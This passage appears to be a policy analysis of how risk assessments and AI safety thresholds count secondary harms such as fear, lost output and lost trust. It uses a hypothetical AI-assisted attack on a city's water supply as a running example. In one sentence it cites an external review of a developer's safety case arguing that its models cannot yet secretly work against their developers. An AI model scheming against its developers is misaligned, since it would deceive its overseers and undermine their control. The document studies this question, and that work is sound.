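Sociologists who study disasters have generally found that mass panic is rare, and that most people in danger behave sensibly and help one another. This is a good reason to doubt any scenario in which a false report sends a whole city fleeing. It is a weaker objection to the cases above, because calm people also queue for radiation tests, drive instead of flying and ask for higher returns on risky investments.

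*Perceived coping & concern predict terrorism preparedness in Australia* notes that distress and anxiety in a community typically decline in the months after a major attack, while changes in behaviour can last longer. People were still travelling significantly less on the London Underground a year after the 2005 bombings. So a survey a year after an attack might find little anxiety even though businesses were still losing customers.

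Much of the lost business may move elsewhere. In 2001, the firms in and around the World Trade Center could have lost $43 billion of output but lost only $12 billion, because 95% of them relocated fairly quickly. Of the 114,126 people who worked for them, only 4,511 worked for firms that closed, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *The Cost of 9/11*. Nearly 88% worked for firms that moved within Manhattan.

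The Los Angeles study leaves out this kind of adaptation, as its authors acknowledge. It also counts only losses in Los Angeles County. If an investor builds an office in San Diego instead, Los Angeles loses the whole investment, but the United States may lose very little. The national loss could be much smaller than $15 billion, so comparing the study's estimate with a threshold requires first deciding whose losses count.

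Studies can also easily overestimate losses by ignoring substitution. Giesecke and colleagues report that an earlier study by Gordon and colleagues put the cost of Americans' fear of flying after the 2001 attacks at about $240 billion of GDP. Rose's team estimated the cost at around $100 billion after allowing for the downturn that had already begun and for people and firms switching to alternatives.

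Loss of trust is the hardest secondary harm to compare with the others, because none of the figures above includes it. Trust can even rise after an attack, as Americans' trust in their federal government did for a time after September 2001. Researchers could measure the change by asking the same survey question before an event and repeatedly afterward until the answers returned to normal, ideally also in a similar place where no such event had happened. Without such data, the two-year fall in trust in the hypothetical water attack is a guess.

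In the Los Angeles study, trust matters only through its effect on spending and investment. As a rough price for reassurance, Giesecke and colleagues calculated that a second month of decontamination would cost another $1.9 billion in lost output, on top of the cleaning bill. If half the loss from fear came from worry about lingering radiation, the extra month would be worthwhile only if it reduced that half by at least 31%.

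Rose (2022), in *Behavioral Economic Consequences of Disasters*, thinks official calculations should include losses from fear, and treats reducing those losses as one of the benefits of preparing for and recovering from disasters.

### Using the ratios to set a threshold

Even when secondary harm is much larger than direct harm, including it doesn't necessarily change whether an event counts as severe. The next table shows whether it would for each event, assuming that an AI model caused the event through conduct that the relevant framework or law covers.

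| Event | SB 53: more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in property | OpenAI: thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Goiânia | Yes, if at least 19 people had serious mental disorders | Only if thousands of people suffered grave mental harm |
| Jaguar Land Rover | Yes, if lost output counts as lost property | No, the loss is far too small |
| Simulated dirty bomb | No, the 450 dead and seriously injured are enough | No, the total loss is only about $17 billion |
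| September 2001 | No, the deaths are enough | No, the deaths are enough |

The ratio of secondary to direct harm for a dirty bomb is one of the most quoted in this literature, but adding the cost of fear changes neither result. Secondary harm matters most for events that kill few people and destroy little, especially when the threshold is low.

The ratios therefore give legislators and companies good reason to check whether their definitions would miss an attack like the one on Jaguar Land Rover. But they vary too much to use as a multiplier on a count of deaths. Within the Los Angeles study alone, the ratio ranges from about 0.02, counting only the first-year loss from fear, to about 640.

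A death toll is also a poor predictor of how people will react. In a related survey by the same group, respondents read about either the dirty bomb, with 180 deaths, or an earthquake near Los Angeles, with 195. In both scenarios, officials declared the area safe after 30 days. Burns's *RDD Attack on Los Angeles* reports that the bomb caused much more concern and made people more reluctant to visit the city or do business there. Earlier work by Burns and Slovic found that cyberterrorism also worried people considerably more than earthquakes did, which suggests that reactions to earthquakes would be a bad guide to reactions to an AI-assisted cyberattack.

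These cases are probably unrepresentative. Researchers study Chernobyl and the September 2001 attacks partly because the reactions to them were so large, and they rarely study the secondary harm of events that drew little reaction, such as a minor chemical leak. An average over famous disasters would therefore overstate the usual secondary harm.

The ratio of secondary to direct harm can't be calculated for an event that never happened. If a model spreads a false report of poisoned water, many people may go to hospital, but there is no direct harm to divide by because the water is fine.

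## How do national risk assessments and incident scales score these harms?

The ratio of secondary to direct harm varies too much to serve as a multiplier, but American officials have used something similar to estimate psychological distress. The British and Dutch governments instead ask experts to score distress and disruption separately from casualties. Officials and researchers also grade incidents after they happen, mostly using scales that describe each level briefly in words.

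### The American formula for distress

In 2011 the US Department of Homeland Security compared 23 kinds of national emergency, from floods to nuclear terrorism. Its unclassified account, *Strategic National Risk Assessment 2011* (2015), covers six kinds of harm: deaths, injuries and illnesses, direct economic loss, displacement from home, psychological distress and environmental damage.

Distress was the hardest of these to estimate, because researchers had mostly studied its effects on individuals, families and communities, and DHS needed a national figure for each kind of event. The academics it consulted proposed a formula that uses numbers DHS already had:

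Distressed people = event factor × (5 × deaths + injuries and illnesses + ½ × people displaced)

The weights are based on research that found losing a loved one to be the most severe stressor, followed by injury and then displacement. People count as displaced if they are forced to leave home for at least two days. The event factor runs from 1.0 for familiar events, such as floods, to 1.3 for unfamiliar and dreaded ones, such as a biological attack.

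Suppose a flood kills 10 people, injures 100 and displaces 5,000.

| Harm | Number of people | Weight | Distressed people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| Injuries | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Displacement | 5,000 | ½ | 2,500 |
| Total, with an event factor of 1.0 | | | 2,650 |

DHS's experts called a score below 50,000 "low", one between 50,000 and 1 million "moderate", and anything higher "high". The flood therefore rates "low". A biological attack with the same casualties and displacement would score higher, at 3,445, but would still rate "low".

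In this formula, a distressed person is someone whose reactions are serious enough to impair daily life, whether or not a doctor would diagnose a disorder. The experts expected four in five to recover, which leaves 530 people with serious and prolonged distress after the flood, a figure closer to a count of psychosocial casualties. They thought good preparation could reduce the share who don't recover from about 20% to 5–10%.

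Displacement accounts for 94% of the flood's score. The formula gives the same weight to a family that spends two nights with relatives and a family that loses its house, although DHS acknowledges that the second family would suffer much more.

### What the formula can't detect

The formula uses direct harm and displacement to estimate distress, so it works badly when distress has other causes. The hypothetical water attack causes four deaths, 20 serious injuries and an assumed 2,000 lasting mental disorders, but displaces nobody. It scores only 40, or 52 with the highest event factor. The 2,000 disorders are invented, so they don't show that the formula is wrong, but fear about poisoned water can't change the score unless it also kills, injures or displaces someone.

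If a model only writes false reports and nobody dies, falls ill or leaves home because of them, the score is zero. The event factor doesn't change this, because it multiplies the other terms.

Pandemics show the opposite problem. DHS's best estimate for an influenza pandemic is 78 million distressed people, more than ten times the score of any other natural or accidental event it assessed. Nearly the whole score is a count of people with flu, because DHS assumed that a quarter of the population would fall ill, which in 2011 was about 78 million Americans. DHS concedes that its injury and illness figures mix permanent, debilitating injuries with temporary illness.

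The event factors are questionable too. DHS gave cyberattacks a factor of 1.0, the same as floods, and earthquakes 1.1, although cyberterrorism worried people more in Burns and Slovic's research. The cyberattack factor made no difference, because DHS had too little information on deaths, injuries and displacement to calculate scores for cyberattacks.

### Keeping the harms apart

DHS reported its six kinds of harm separately and left officials to decide how much each should matter. The National Research Council, an American scientific advisory body, had recommended against combining them in an assessment that covered both terrorism and natural disasters, given the state of risk science. DHS also didn't put a dollar value on deaths.

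DHS counted direct economic losses, including destroyed property, interrupted business, and medical and clean-up costs. It left out losses at suppliers and losses from households cutting their spending because it had too little time and money to estimate them and no widely agreed method. It noted that these losses are often larger than direct ones and called leaving them out a serious limitation. For floods and wildfires, it mostly counted only property and crop losses because it had no estimates of interrupted business.

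DHS was more inclusive in choosing which events to assess. An earthquake had to cause more than $100 million in direct losses, but some events had no minimum. DHS explained that this allowed it to include an event that became a national emergency through its psychological impact, even if it caused few casualties and little economic loss.

### The UK's seven dimensions

The UK government scores distress directly. It starts with a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of a risk, excluding very unlikely variations. According to an official guide published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), the department responsible for a risk writes the scenario and fills in a spreadsheet about its effects. A unit of the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates government business, then converts the answers into scores from 0 to 5, based on the scope, scale and duration of the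 harm.

Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) gives seven dimensions of impact:

- human welfare
- behaviour
- essential services
- the economy
- the environment
- security
- international relations

Secondary harm can appear under several of these dimensions. Casualties include people whose mental health suffers, and economic damage includes lost working hours. The behavioural dimension covers changes in what people do and their level of outrage. The inquiry's published guide also lists "public perception" as an indicator, but the government has no separate score for trust.

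The Cabinet Office counts deaths only if they are "directly attributable" to the incident, but illness, injury and mental harm only have to result from it. If a driver fleeing a false alarm died in a crash, assessors might leave out the death but count a passenger's injuries.

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), the current edition, dates from July 14. Its five impact bands are minor, limited, moderate, significant and catastrophic, according to the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). The 2026 edition raised water infrastructure failure to catastrophic because new analysis found much greater effects on essential services. That risk now has the same impact and likelihood scores as a pandemic, with a 5–25% chance over five years. The change shows that disruption to services can push a risk into the highest band, though a single city without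 treated water for three days would be a much smaller event.

The register also includes a new scenario for a cyberattack on water systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that the government expects a major disruption of this kind to cause mental as well as physical casualties.

### An average or the worst score?

The UK has changed how it combines its scores, which matters a great deal for secondary harm. The government's older *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies* scored five dimensions and took the mean. One was psychological impact, which included widespread anxiety, loss of confidence and outrage. Another was economic harm, defined as the effect on the whole economy rather than the cost of repairs, so lost output counted.

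In the 2026 guide, the government describes impact as "driven by the most severe consequences" across the seven dimensions. The guide doesn't give a formula, but the wording suggests that one very high score now matters more than it would in an average. The table shows the difference for two invented events, using the older five dimensions.

| | Widespread panic, nothing else | Moderate accident |
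|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 0 | 2 |
| Illness and injury | 0 | 2 |
| Social disruption | 0 | 2 |
| Economic harm | 0 | 2 |
| Psychological impact | 5 | 2 |
| Mean score | 1 | 2 |
| Highest score | 5 | 2 |

The panic ranks below the accident by mean score but far above it by highest score. A government that averages its scores will therefore almost always rate purely psychological harm as minor, however severe it is. Using the highest score instead gives such harm much more weight, but one doubtful judgment about public outrage could then decide the result.

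Averaging causes a further problem because the UK's impact scale is logarithmic, so each step up represents a multiple of the harm below it. If each step meant ten times as much harm, averaging scores of 1 and 5 would give 3, but averaging the underlying amounts of harm would give a score of about 4.7.

### Harms that arrive together or slowly

According to the inquiry's guide, assessors scored only single events and listed related risks beside each one without scoring the combination. A cyberattack on a water plant and a campaign of false reports about it would have been two separate risks. Professional Security's *UK risk register digest* criticised the 2023 edition for using the word "cascading" only twice in relation to linked failures. The 2026 edition has eight linked scenarios alongside 87 standalone risks.

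The register covers emergencies with a beginning and an end. The government assesses gradual problems separately, including climate change and the evolving effects of AI, although departments must show how these make emergencies worse. A slow decline in trust in courts or health agencies therefore fits the register poorly, but a sudden one might fit better, since the 2026 edition added a risk of interference in democracy and the guide lists disinformation and the erosion of public trust among hostile states' tactics.

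### The Dutch criteria for democracy and social unrest

The Netherlands comes closest to scoring institutional trust. The National Network of Safety and Security Analysts (ANV) produces its assessments, which were annual until 2014 and have been less frequent since. ANV's *Leidraad risicobeoordeling Rijksbrede Risicoanalyse Nationale Veiligheid* (2022), the scoring guide for the most recent full assessment, names organisations ranging from an economics institute to the civil and military intelligence services.

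The criteria follow six national security interests. In RIVM's *Leidraad risicobeoordeling Geïntegreerde risicoanalyse Nationale Veiligheid* (2019), published by the Dutch public health institute, the interest called social and political stability has three criteria:

- disruption of daily life
- harm to the democratic state under the rule of law
- social impact

Economic harm has two criteria, one for costs and one for damage to the vitality of the Dutch economy. The 2019 guide also has criteria for the legitimacy of international institutions.

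Dutch regional authorities use similar criteria. They define disruption of daily life as a loss of freedom to move around and gather in public, which keeps people from taking part in ordinary social life, and social and psychological impact as a behavioural reaction in the population marked by expressions of fear and anger. An earlier national definition required that others be able to hear, see or read the reaction. Protests and angry posts are easier to observe than private distress, but that definition would miss a person who becomes depressed and stays at home.

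Clingendael's *Bijlage 3 risicobeoordeling*, a related scale from a Dutch institute of international relations, shows how a government might sort levels of trust into bands. It covers threats to a peaceful society and democracy across the EU. In a lower band, people are dissatisfied with politicians, but not enough to damage the foundations of society. In a higher band, some member states have regular conflict between groups or "virtually no trust" in national and European politicians and institutions. In the highest band shown, the same is true of almost all member states.

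Conflict and lost trust are alternative criteria, so a collapse in trust is enough by itself. But the bands leave a wide gap between dissatisfaction and almost no trust. A fall in trust from 70% to 50%, as in the hypothetical water attack, would be serious for a water authority, but half the residents would still trust it.

ANV has combined its criteria scores in a weighted sum, but the Dutch regional method is changing. *Achtergronddocument bij Handleiding Regionale Risico inventarisatie en analyse* (2026), from the Dutch institute for public safety (NIPV), describes a review, begun in late 2022, in which all 25 of the country's safety regions were asked what they needed from a new method.

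Canada's federal method, the All Hazards Risk Assessment, is broadly similar. Federal departments write scenarios and rate them in six categories: people, the economy, the environment, territorial security, Canada's reputation and influence, and society and psychosocial effects. Psychosocial harm also had its own category in the older British method.

### Scales for incidents

National risk assessments cover events that haven't happened yet. Governments and researchers also use scales to grade real incidents, often within hours and with little information. The table describes five of these scales that are relevant to secondary harm.

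| Scale | Who grades the incident | Secondary harm it covers | How it combines different harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| US cyber incident severity schema | Federal cybersecurity agencies | Public confidence | Any one harm is enough |
| China's standard for grading cyber incidents | The affected organisation or the authorities | Harm to society | Sufficiently serious social harm can be enough |
| Breakout Scale | Whoever analyses the influence operation | Spread of a message, and the reaction it provokes | One ladder of six steps |
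| OECD definitions of AI incidents | Whoever classifies the report | Harm to communities | Any one harm is enough |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | A language model that reads incident reports | Several categories of harm | Separate ratings |

The 2016 American schema runs from level 0 to level 5. An incident reaches level 3 if it is likely to have a demonstrable impact on any one of several areas, including public health, national security, economic security and public confidence. The schema doesn't define public confidence or explain how to measure it. Level 5 requires an imminent threat to large-scale infrastructure services, the stability of the national government or American lives, so a loss of confidence wouldn't normally reach it unless it threatened the government's stability.

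The US government also scores cyber incidents from 0 to 100, using a weighted average of factors such as the effect on services and the difficulty of recovery. A weighted average is easier to reproduce than a verbal judgment, provided that assessors agree on the inputs.

China's standard divides cyber incidents into four grades according to the importance of the affected system, the business loss and the harm to society. Under its 2007 version, an incident could reach the top grade through social impact alone, for example by affecting most of a province and causing social unrest. Officials can measure the area affected, but they still have to decide what counts as unrest.

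Ben Nimmo, a researcher of online influence operations, published the Breakout Scale in 2020. An operation is in category 1 if its messages stay within one community on one platform. It moves up as the messages reach more communities and platforms, then the mainstream media in category 4, and celebrities in category 5. Category 6 is for an operation that provokes a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence.

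Nimmo's categories depend mostly on things an analyst can look up, so two analysts with the same evidence should often agree, at least about the middle of the scale. But the scale measures how far a message spreads, and a widely repeated message may have little effect. If newspapers repeated the false reports about poisoned water, the campaign would reach category 4 whether 30 people went to hospital or 30,000.

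The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an association of mostly wealthy countries, published definitions of AI incidents in 2024. They resemble the EU's definition of a serious incident but also include harm to communities. The OECD also defines an "AI disaster", which disrupts a community or society so badly that the disruption may test or exceed its ability to cope. This definition has no minimum number of deaths. The OECD sorts incidents into types without scoring them, so two events of the same type can differ enormously in size.

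The AI Incident Tracker from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) uses a language model to classify reports and rate the severity of the harm. The model can apply the same instructions to thousands of reports, which people would struggle to do. But if it consistently misreads accounts of emotional harm, its ratings of that harm will be consistently wrong. The tracker also depends on what journalists report, and they are more likely to mention a death than several hundred cases of anxiety.

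### Do the raters agree?

The usual test of a scoring method is to have several people score the same case independently and compare their answers. Neither the Cabinet Office's 2023 account of its method nor DHS's account of its distress formula includes results from such a test.

The UK uses "expert challenge", in which panels from government, industry, charities and universities review the departments' scores, look for uncertainty and help to resolve inconsistencies. The guide that the inquiry published listed a group of behavioural scientists among them. This review probably improves the scores, since a department may have reasons to exaggerate a risk it wants money for or play down one it would be blamed for. But a single agreed score doesn't show how far apart the experts were at the start.

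The UK publishes a confidence rating for each risk, which reflects the quality of the evidence, the assumptions and the influence of outside events. Lines on the risk chart show the uncertainty, and a wide line means the score is doubtful, though its width is based on the judgment of the people who produced the score.

### Arbitrary weights

Critics object that the weights in these methods have little evidence behind them. DHS largely agrees about its own formula. It had no time to investigate the weights thoroughly or test how much they affected the results, and the experts advised "extreme caution" in using them. The research supports giving bereavement more weight than injury, but it doesn't show that a death distresses exactly five times as many people as an injury.

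The scores that DHS published for 12 natural and accidental events allow a rough test of how much the weights matter. Halving every weight moves wildfires, volcanic eruptions and accidental releases of radiation from moderate to low. Doubling every weight moves only earthquakes, from low to moderate. The other events stay in their bands because the bands are wide. Changing one weight relative to the others could have a larger effect, especially for hurricanes, whose score comes mainly from displacement.

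The size of the event affects the score more than the weights do. DHS's distress scores for earthquakes range from 90 to 1.4 million, which covers all three bands. DHS argues that it was aiming for estimates accurate to within a factor of ten, which is often enough to compare hazards that differ by much more.

Weights are hard to avoid altogether, since even a simple mean gives every dimension the same weight, which is itself a judgment. DHS avoided weighing deaths against dollars by leaving that decision to the officials who used its findings. The Dutch have repeated the calculation with different sets of weights to check whether the ranking changes. This shows which risks rank high under almost any weighting, but not whether distress should count for a tenth or a hundredth as much as death.

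The Dutch method has drawn criticism in academic journals. In a thesis on assessing risks to critical infrastructure, Nas refers to a 2013 debate about the method's value involving Vlek, Ale, Cox and Lowrie, and Pruyt, Wijnmalen and Bökkerink.

### Expert guesswork

Weights matter more because experts have trouble predicting distress. In their best-known attempt, they greatly overestimated how many New Yorkers would suffer lasting emotional distress from the September 2001 attacks, according to a research review cited by DHS. Some therapists also used methods that later proved harmful.

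Research on past disasters is only a rough guide. According to DHS, about 10% of the events studied caused little distress or distress that passed quickly. In about 50%, distress was common but fewer than a quarter of people had a mental disorder. In the other 40%, a quarter or more did. DHS warns that the 40% figure may be too high, because researchers tend to study the worst disasters and vulnerable populations.

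These objections apply to casualties and money as well. Nobody knows how many people a future nuclear attack would kill, and DHS also relied on experts to estimate how often terrorists would succeed. But an estimated death toll can eventually be checked against an agreed count, while experts can still disagree about the amount of distress years after the event. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*, a review of the UK's method, points out that assessing a country's risks is inherently different from assessing an engineering plant. Engineers can learn from many similar plants, but a country has only a few comparable emergencies.

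Governments reply that leaving out a harm is also a guess, because it amounts to scoring that harm as zero. DHS, for example, warns that an assessment limited to easily quantified harms would give a biased comparison. UK Cabinet Office officials say they included more impacts and data in response to the COVID-19 pandemic.

### Double counting

Some of the American scores overlap. DHS calculates distress from displacement and also reports displacement separately, so the same evacuees raise a hurricane's score in both categories. DHS does not add the two scores together, but it identified pandemics and hurricanes as high risks partly because they scored high in most categories, and that comparison counts displacement twice.

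DHS also found some overlap between its displacement and injury data. For at least one event, it took the number of displaced people from a disaster database whose totals include the injured. It accepted this because disasters usually displace far more people than they injure, so the error was small for a method accurate to within a factor of ten.

In the British method, a worker who is too frightened to take the train could appear as a change in behaviour, a loss of working hours and perhaps a disruption to transport. Adding or averaging the scores would count the same reaction three times. Using only the highest score prevents this, but then an event with several separate serious harms scores no higher than an event with just one of them.

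### Ranking events and triggering duties

Governments mostly use these assessments to plan. According to the UK's guide, a risk's position on the chart helps officials decide whether it needs its own plan or general plans will do. *Strategic National Risk Assessment (SNRA)*, a training page from FEMA, the US emergency management agency, describes the American assessment as information for prioritising preparedness. RAND (2018), a research organisation, built a later risk assessment for DHS, also to set priorities.

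A ranking can still be correct despite errors that would make a threshold useless. If DHS's distress formula doubled the true figure for every event, the order of events would stay the same, but a duty that began at 50,000 distressed people would wrongly apply to events that distressed only 25,000. Accuracy to within a factor of ten is also far too coarse for a threshold like SB 53's, since an estimate of 50 casualties could mean anywhere from five to 500.

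Scoring mistakes also have different consequences. If British officials put a flood one band too high, they may spend too much time planning for floods, but they can correct the score in the next edition. If an AI developer misjudges whether a risk is catastrophic, it may break the law or leave a dangerous model without safeguards. DHS also multiplies the harm from each event by how often it expects the event to happen, a step that most AI thresholds lack.

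The distinction isn't absolute, because some scores already have consequences. According to Nas, infrastructure counts as critical under the Dutch method if its failure would reach the minimum for any one of the economic, physical or social criteria. For the most critical category, the failure must also set off failures elsewhere. In the United States, a cyber incident at level 3 or above counts as "significant", and federal agencies then have to coordinate their response. China requires operators to report sufficiently serious cyber incidents within hours. In these systems, officials or operators have to act on a judgment about social harm or public confidence before anyone has measured either.

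## Should a threshold count harm that comes through other people's reactions?

Reaching an AI risk threshold may require a company to add safeguards or delay a release, so it matters which harms count toward it. Supporters of narrow thresholds want to count only deaths, injuries and destroyed property, while supporters of wide ones also want to count harm that depends on how patients, customers and investors respond.

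### Keeping attention on the worst outcomes

OpenAI defends its high threshold roughly as follows. A safety team has limited time, and if it has to study every rumour and market dip, it may miss a model that can help someone make a pathogen.

According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), work on intolerable risks also draws on arms control, international humanitarian law and the ethics of absolute constraints. An absolute ban works best against an act that everyone can recognise, such as using nerve gas. It is hard to imagine a similar ban on lowering public confidence.

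But how much harm a threshold requires and which kinds of harm it counts are separate choices. OpenAI could count lost output and disabling mental illness in full and still require thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. The attack on Jaguar Land Rover would still fall far below the threshold.

A threshold that counts fewer kinds of harm should be set lower. The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (CLTC) at the University of California, Berkeley, makes this point in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, following Koessler and colleagues. Suppose a government would tolerate at most $4 billion in total losses from an attack, and lost output is usually three times property damage. A threshold that counts only property damage should then be $1 billion. Setting it at $4 billion would allow attacks that cost up to $16 billion in total.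 In practice the ratio varies too much for anyone to make this adjustment reliably, which is a good reason to count lost output itself.

The CLTC offers a better argument for a high bar. It recommends against treating every detectable increase in risk as intolerable, because that would discourage developers from testing carefully. A sensitive test might well find that each new model writes slightly more alarming rumours than the last, and a threshold that counted such small increases would apply to almost every model.

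The drawbacks of a wide threshold also depend on what happens when a model crosses it. The CLTC suggests that some thresholds should lead to closer risk management instead of a halt. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation criticizes California's law for setting no minimum standard for developers' commitments. The lack of a minimum standard implies that counting more harms under SB 53 would mostly lead to more assessment and reporting.

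### What people can count

Deaths are easier to count than distress or lost trust. This is a strong argument against counting lost trust, but a much weaker one against counting lost output or diagnosed mental illness, which economists and doctors routinely measure. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that safety engineers have traditionally dealt with physical and environmental harm, and increasingly deal with some psychological harm.

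Also, only companies that count deaths can make this argument. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its models can't yet secretly work against their developers. The reviewers found no formal definition of "severe harm" and no classification of harms. They would expect to see specific patient outcomes in medicine and a scale of injuries in car safety. A company that leaves "severe" undefined can't justify excluding mental illness by saying it is hard to count.

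Some preference for countable harms is reasonable, but the CLTC warns that assessors who rely entirely on a method that needs meaningful probabilities may look only at dangers for which these can be estimated.

### Harm that other people choose

When a resident reads a false report and drives to hospital, or an investor hears it and sells, the developer doesn't control that decision. We often think that someone's free choice reduces the responsibility of the people who influenced it, so it might seem unfair to count the results against a model.

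However, existing thresholds already count harm that depends on other people's choices. They count the victims of a terrorist who uses a model to make a weapon, even though the terrorist chose to kill. A mother who takes her child to hospital after reading that the water is poisoned makes a much more reasonable choice, so it would be odd to exclude the harm to her.

A supporter of narrow thresholds could reply that harm through other people's reactions is harder to predict. A developer can foresee that a convincing report of poison will send some people to hospital, but it may have no idea whether the number will be 500 or 30,000. This is a fair point, but it supports estimating a range rather than leaving the harm out, and estimates of deaths from a new pathogen are very uncertain too.

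Sometimes the reaction is also the attacker's goal. Someone who invents a report of poisoned water achieves nothing if everyone ignores it. If assessors count only deaths, they may miss what the attacker is trying to achieve, and will underestimate how useful a persuasive model would be to the attacker. But mass panic is rare, so the attacker's goal is a reason to investigate the likely reaction rather than assume it will be large.

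### Trust and lawful speech

The objection about speech is the hardest to answer. Suppose a journalist uses a model to help write an accurate article showing that a water authority hid lead in its pipes. Trust in the authority falls from 70% to 50%, as in the invented attack. If a framework scores only the fall in trust, it treats the journalist and the attacker alike. A developer that wants to avoid a severe rating might then train its model to refuse to help people criticise public bodies.

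The CLTC's definition of intolerable risk includes "an unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms" without specifying who must find it unwelcome. The definition could therefore cover the campaign for women's right to vote, which altered societal norms in a way that many people at the time found very unwelcome.

Counting only the effects of false statements would help, but someone would have to decide what is false, often early in an emergency when officials are unsure. Also, many false statements are legal.

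A better reply is to count what people lose instead of what they believe. Officials can count hospital visits, diagnosed illness and lost trade without deciding how much residents ought to trust anyone. The accurate article might also cause losses, such as lower sales at local cafés, so the threshold would still need a rule about conduct. The rule could limit the count to harm caused through fabricated evidence, impersonation or a covert network of fake accounts.

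This approach would omit a fall in trust that never leads to any other loss. But lost trust can cause deaths in the next emergency. Suppose a city of a million people receives a correct warning not to drink the water, and everyone who distrusts the authority ignores it. If trust falls from 70% to 50%, the number of people who ignore the warning rises from 300,000 to 500,000. If one in 10,000 of them dies, the death toll rises from 30 to 50. Those 20 additional deaths are at least as serious as any others, but nobody could have counted them when trust fell.

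### Harm that falls between assessments

Companies usually assess cyberattacks and manipulation separately. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that separate methods leave gaps in which risks can build up unnoticed, and calls this "the risk fragmentation problem". The paper is mainly about threats to humanity's survival, but the problem also applies to smaller events.

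Suppose stopping the city's water would by itself send 8,000 unexposed people to hospital, and false reports alone would send 2,000. If both happen together, the reports are much more believable and 30,000 people go. The cyber team expects 8,000 and the manipulation team 2,000, so 20,000 visits appear in neither assessment. The CLTC similarly warns that evaluating models individually may understate the risk from their interactions.

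Developers could fix part of the problem by assessing combined scenarios, as the UK now does for some national risks, without changing which harms they count. But if a company counts only deaths and physical injuries, its combined scenario for the water attack will include the same 24 casualties as its assessment of the intrusion alone.

### Four causal tests

A threshold that counts reactions still needs a rule for deciding which ones a model caused. Variant B of the water attack, in which the model only wrote the false reports, is a useful test of such a rule. Suppose again that 30,000 unexposed people went to hospital and that 20,000 would have gone if people had written the reports instead. Suppose also that all 30,000 had read at least one report by the model.

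| Test | Source | Hospital visits attributed to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Did the model directly cause the harm? | An option that Koessler and colleagues discuss | 0 |
| Did it materially contribute? | SB 53 | Up to 30,000, but SB 53 excludes the conduct |
| Is the outcome net new? | OpenAI | No number, only yes or no |
| How much worse is it than in a world without generative AI? | Google | 10,000, or fewer if other uses of AI helped |

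None of the tests attributes the four deaths to the model, because it had no part in stopping the water.

Assessors would disagree about which harms count as "directly caused." Suppose one of the false reports tells residents to purify their water with bleach, and 60 people injure themselves by drinking it. They chose to follow the instruction, but most people would still say the report injured them. If so, a reader's decision doesn't always make a harm indirect.

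A "materially contribute" test can count more harm because it doesn't divide harm between its causes. If a patient read several rumours and the model's report was an important reason for going, the whole visit counts. The count could therefore rise from 10,000 extra visits to 30,000.

Whether an outcome counts as "net new" under OpenAI's test depends on how the company describes it, which gives it considerable influence over the result. Rumours have filled hospitals before, but a rumour that one person can easily spread across a whole city may be new.

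Google's comparison measures the model's marginal contribution, but the comparison world is hard to imagine consistently. Suppose the water authority used its own AI chatbot, which reassured 5,000 people who would otherwise have gone to hospital. Without generative AI, there would have been no chatbot, and 25,000 people would have gone. The comparison therefore attributes only 5,000 visits to generative AI as a whole, because the authority's chatbot offset half the harm from the attacker's model. An assessor judging the attacker's model should remove only that model from the comparison.

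For most of its chemical and biological thresholds, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that people won't become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. This test of probability works for a rare attack but is little help with an amplifier, which may make an attack's consequences worse without changing its likelihood.

A comparative test seems best for deciding on safeguards before release, because it measures what the model adds. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) recommends this approach for misuse. It would base thresholds on expected harm and separate the harm expected without AI from the additional harm that AI enables. Expected harm can be measured in deaths, dollars or hospital visits, so the method doesn't determine which losses to include.

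A contribution test is more practical for reporting an incident afterwards, because doctors can ask patients what they had read, but nobody can observe what would have happened without the model's reports.

### Baselines that move

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) observes that developers' inconsistent baselines cause problems. Two companies could test equally dangerous models and reach opposite conclusions.

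The CLTC is especially worried about comparing a new model with models already available. Suppose each release increases the expected harm by 9%, and every developer considers an increase below 10% acceptable. After ten releases the expected harm is about 2.4 times as high, although each developer has stayed within the limit. The CLTC calls this reasoning a "slippery slope". The problem is worse when developers publish their models' weights, because they can't withdraw those models later.

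People's expectations about false information can also change. The CLTC thinks that society's tolerance for misinformation has grown as social media has become part of daily life. If residents get used to fake warnings, each new model may send fewer of them to hospital, so its marginal contribution will look small. A test that counts only extra hospital visits would show this as an improvement, even though those residents may also ignore a real warning.

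### Why the same report can cause very different harm

Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, tried to explain why events that experts consider minor sometimes lead to enormous losses. Their main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. They thought the radiation was unlikely to kill anyone, but the accident devastated the company that owned the plant, led to stricter regulation and reduced reactor operation worldwide.

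In their account, news of an event passes through "amplification stations", including scientists, public agencies, news media, activists and friends. Each one passes on part of the information and adds its own interpretation. People act on what they hear, causing secondary impacts such as lost sales, lower property prices, protests and higher insurance costs. These impacts often depend less on the number of deaths or injuries than on whether people think institutions handled the risk well, whether they can blame someone and whether they consider the process fair.

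The stations can also make people worry too little. Kasperson and colleagues give indoor radon, smoking and driving without a seat belt as examples of serious risks that caused relatively little public concern.

AI models could affect several parts of this process. Kasperson and colleagues note that people tend to believe a claim more when they hear it repeatedly, especially from different sources. One person using a model could easily post the same false claim under hundreds of names. Who delivers the message matters too. A report on environmental risk hosted by the UK government found, unexpectedly, that people considered the newsreader Trevor McDonald an extremely trustworthy source. A forged recording of someone like him would probably cause more alarm than the same words from a stranger.

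But the size of the reaction also depends on people neither the model nor its user controls. The table shows hypothetical numbers of hospital visits after the same false report.

| | The authority issues a quick, convincing denial | It doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| News outlets ignore the report | 500 | 3,000 |
| News outlets repeat it | 4,000 | 30,000 |

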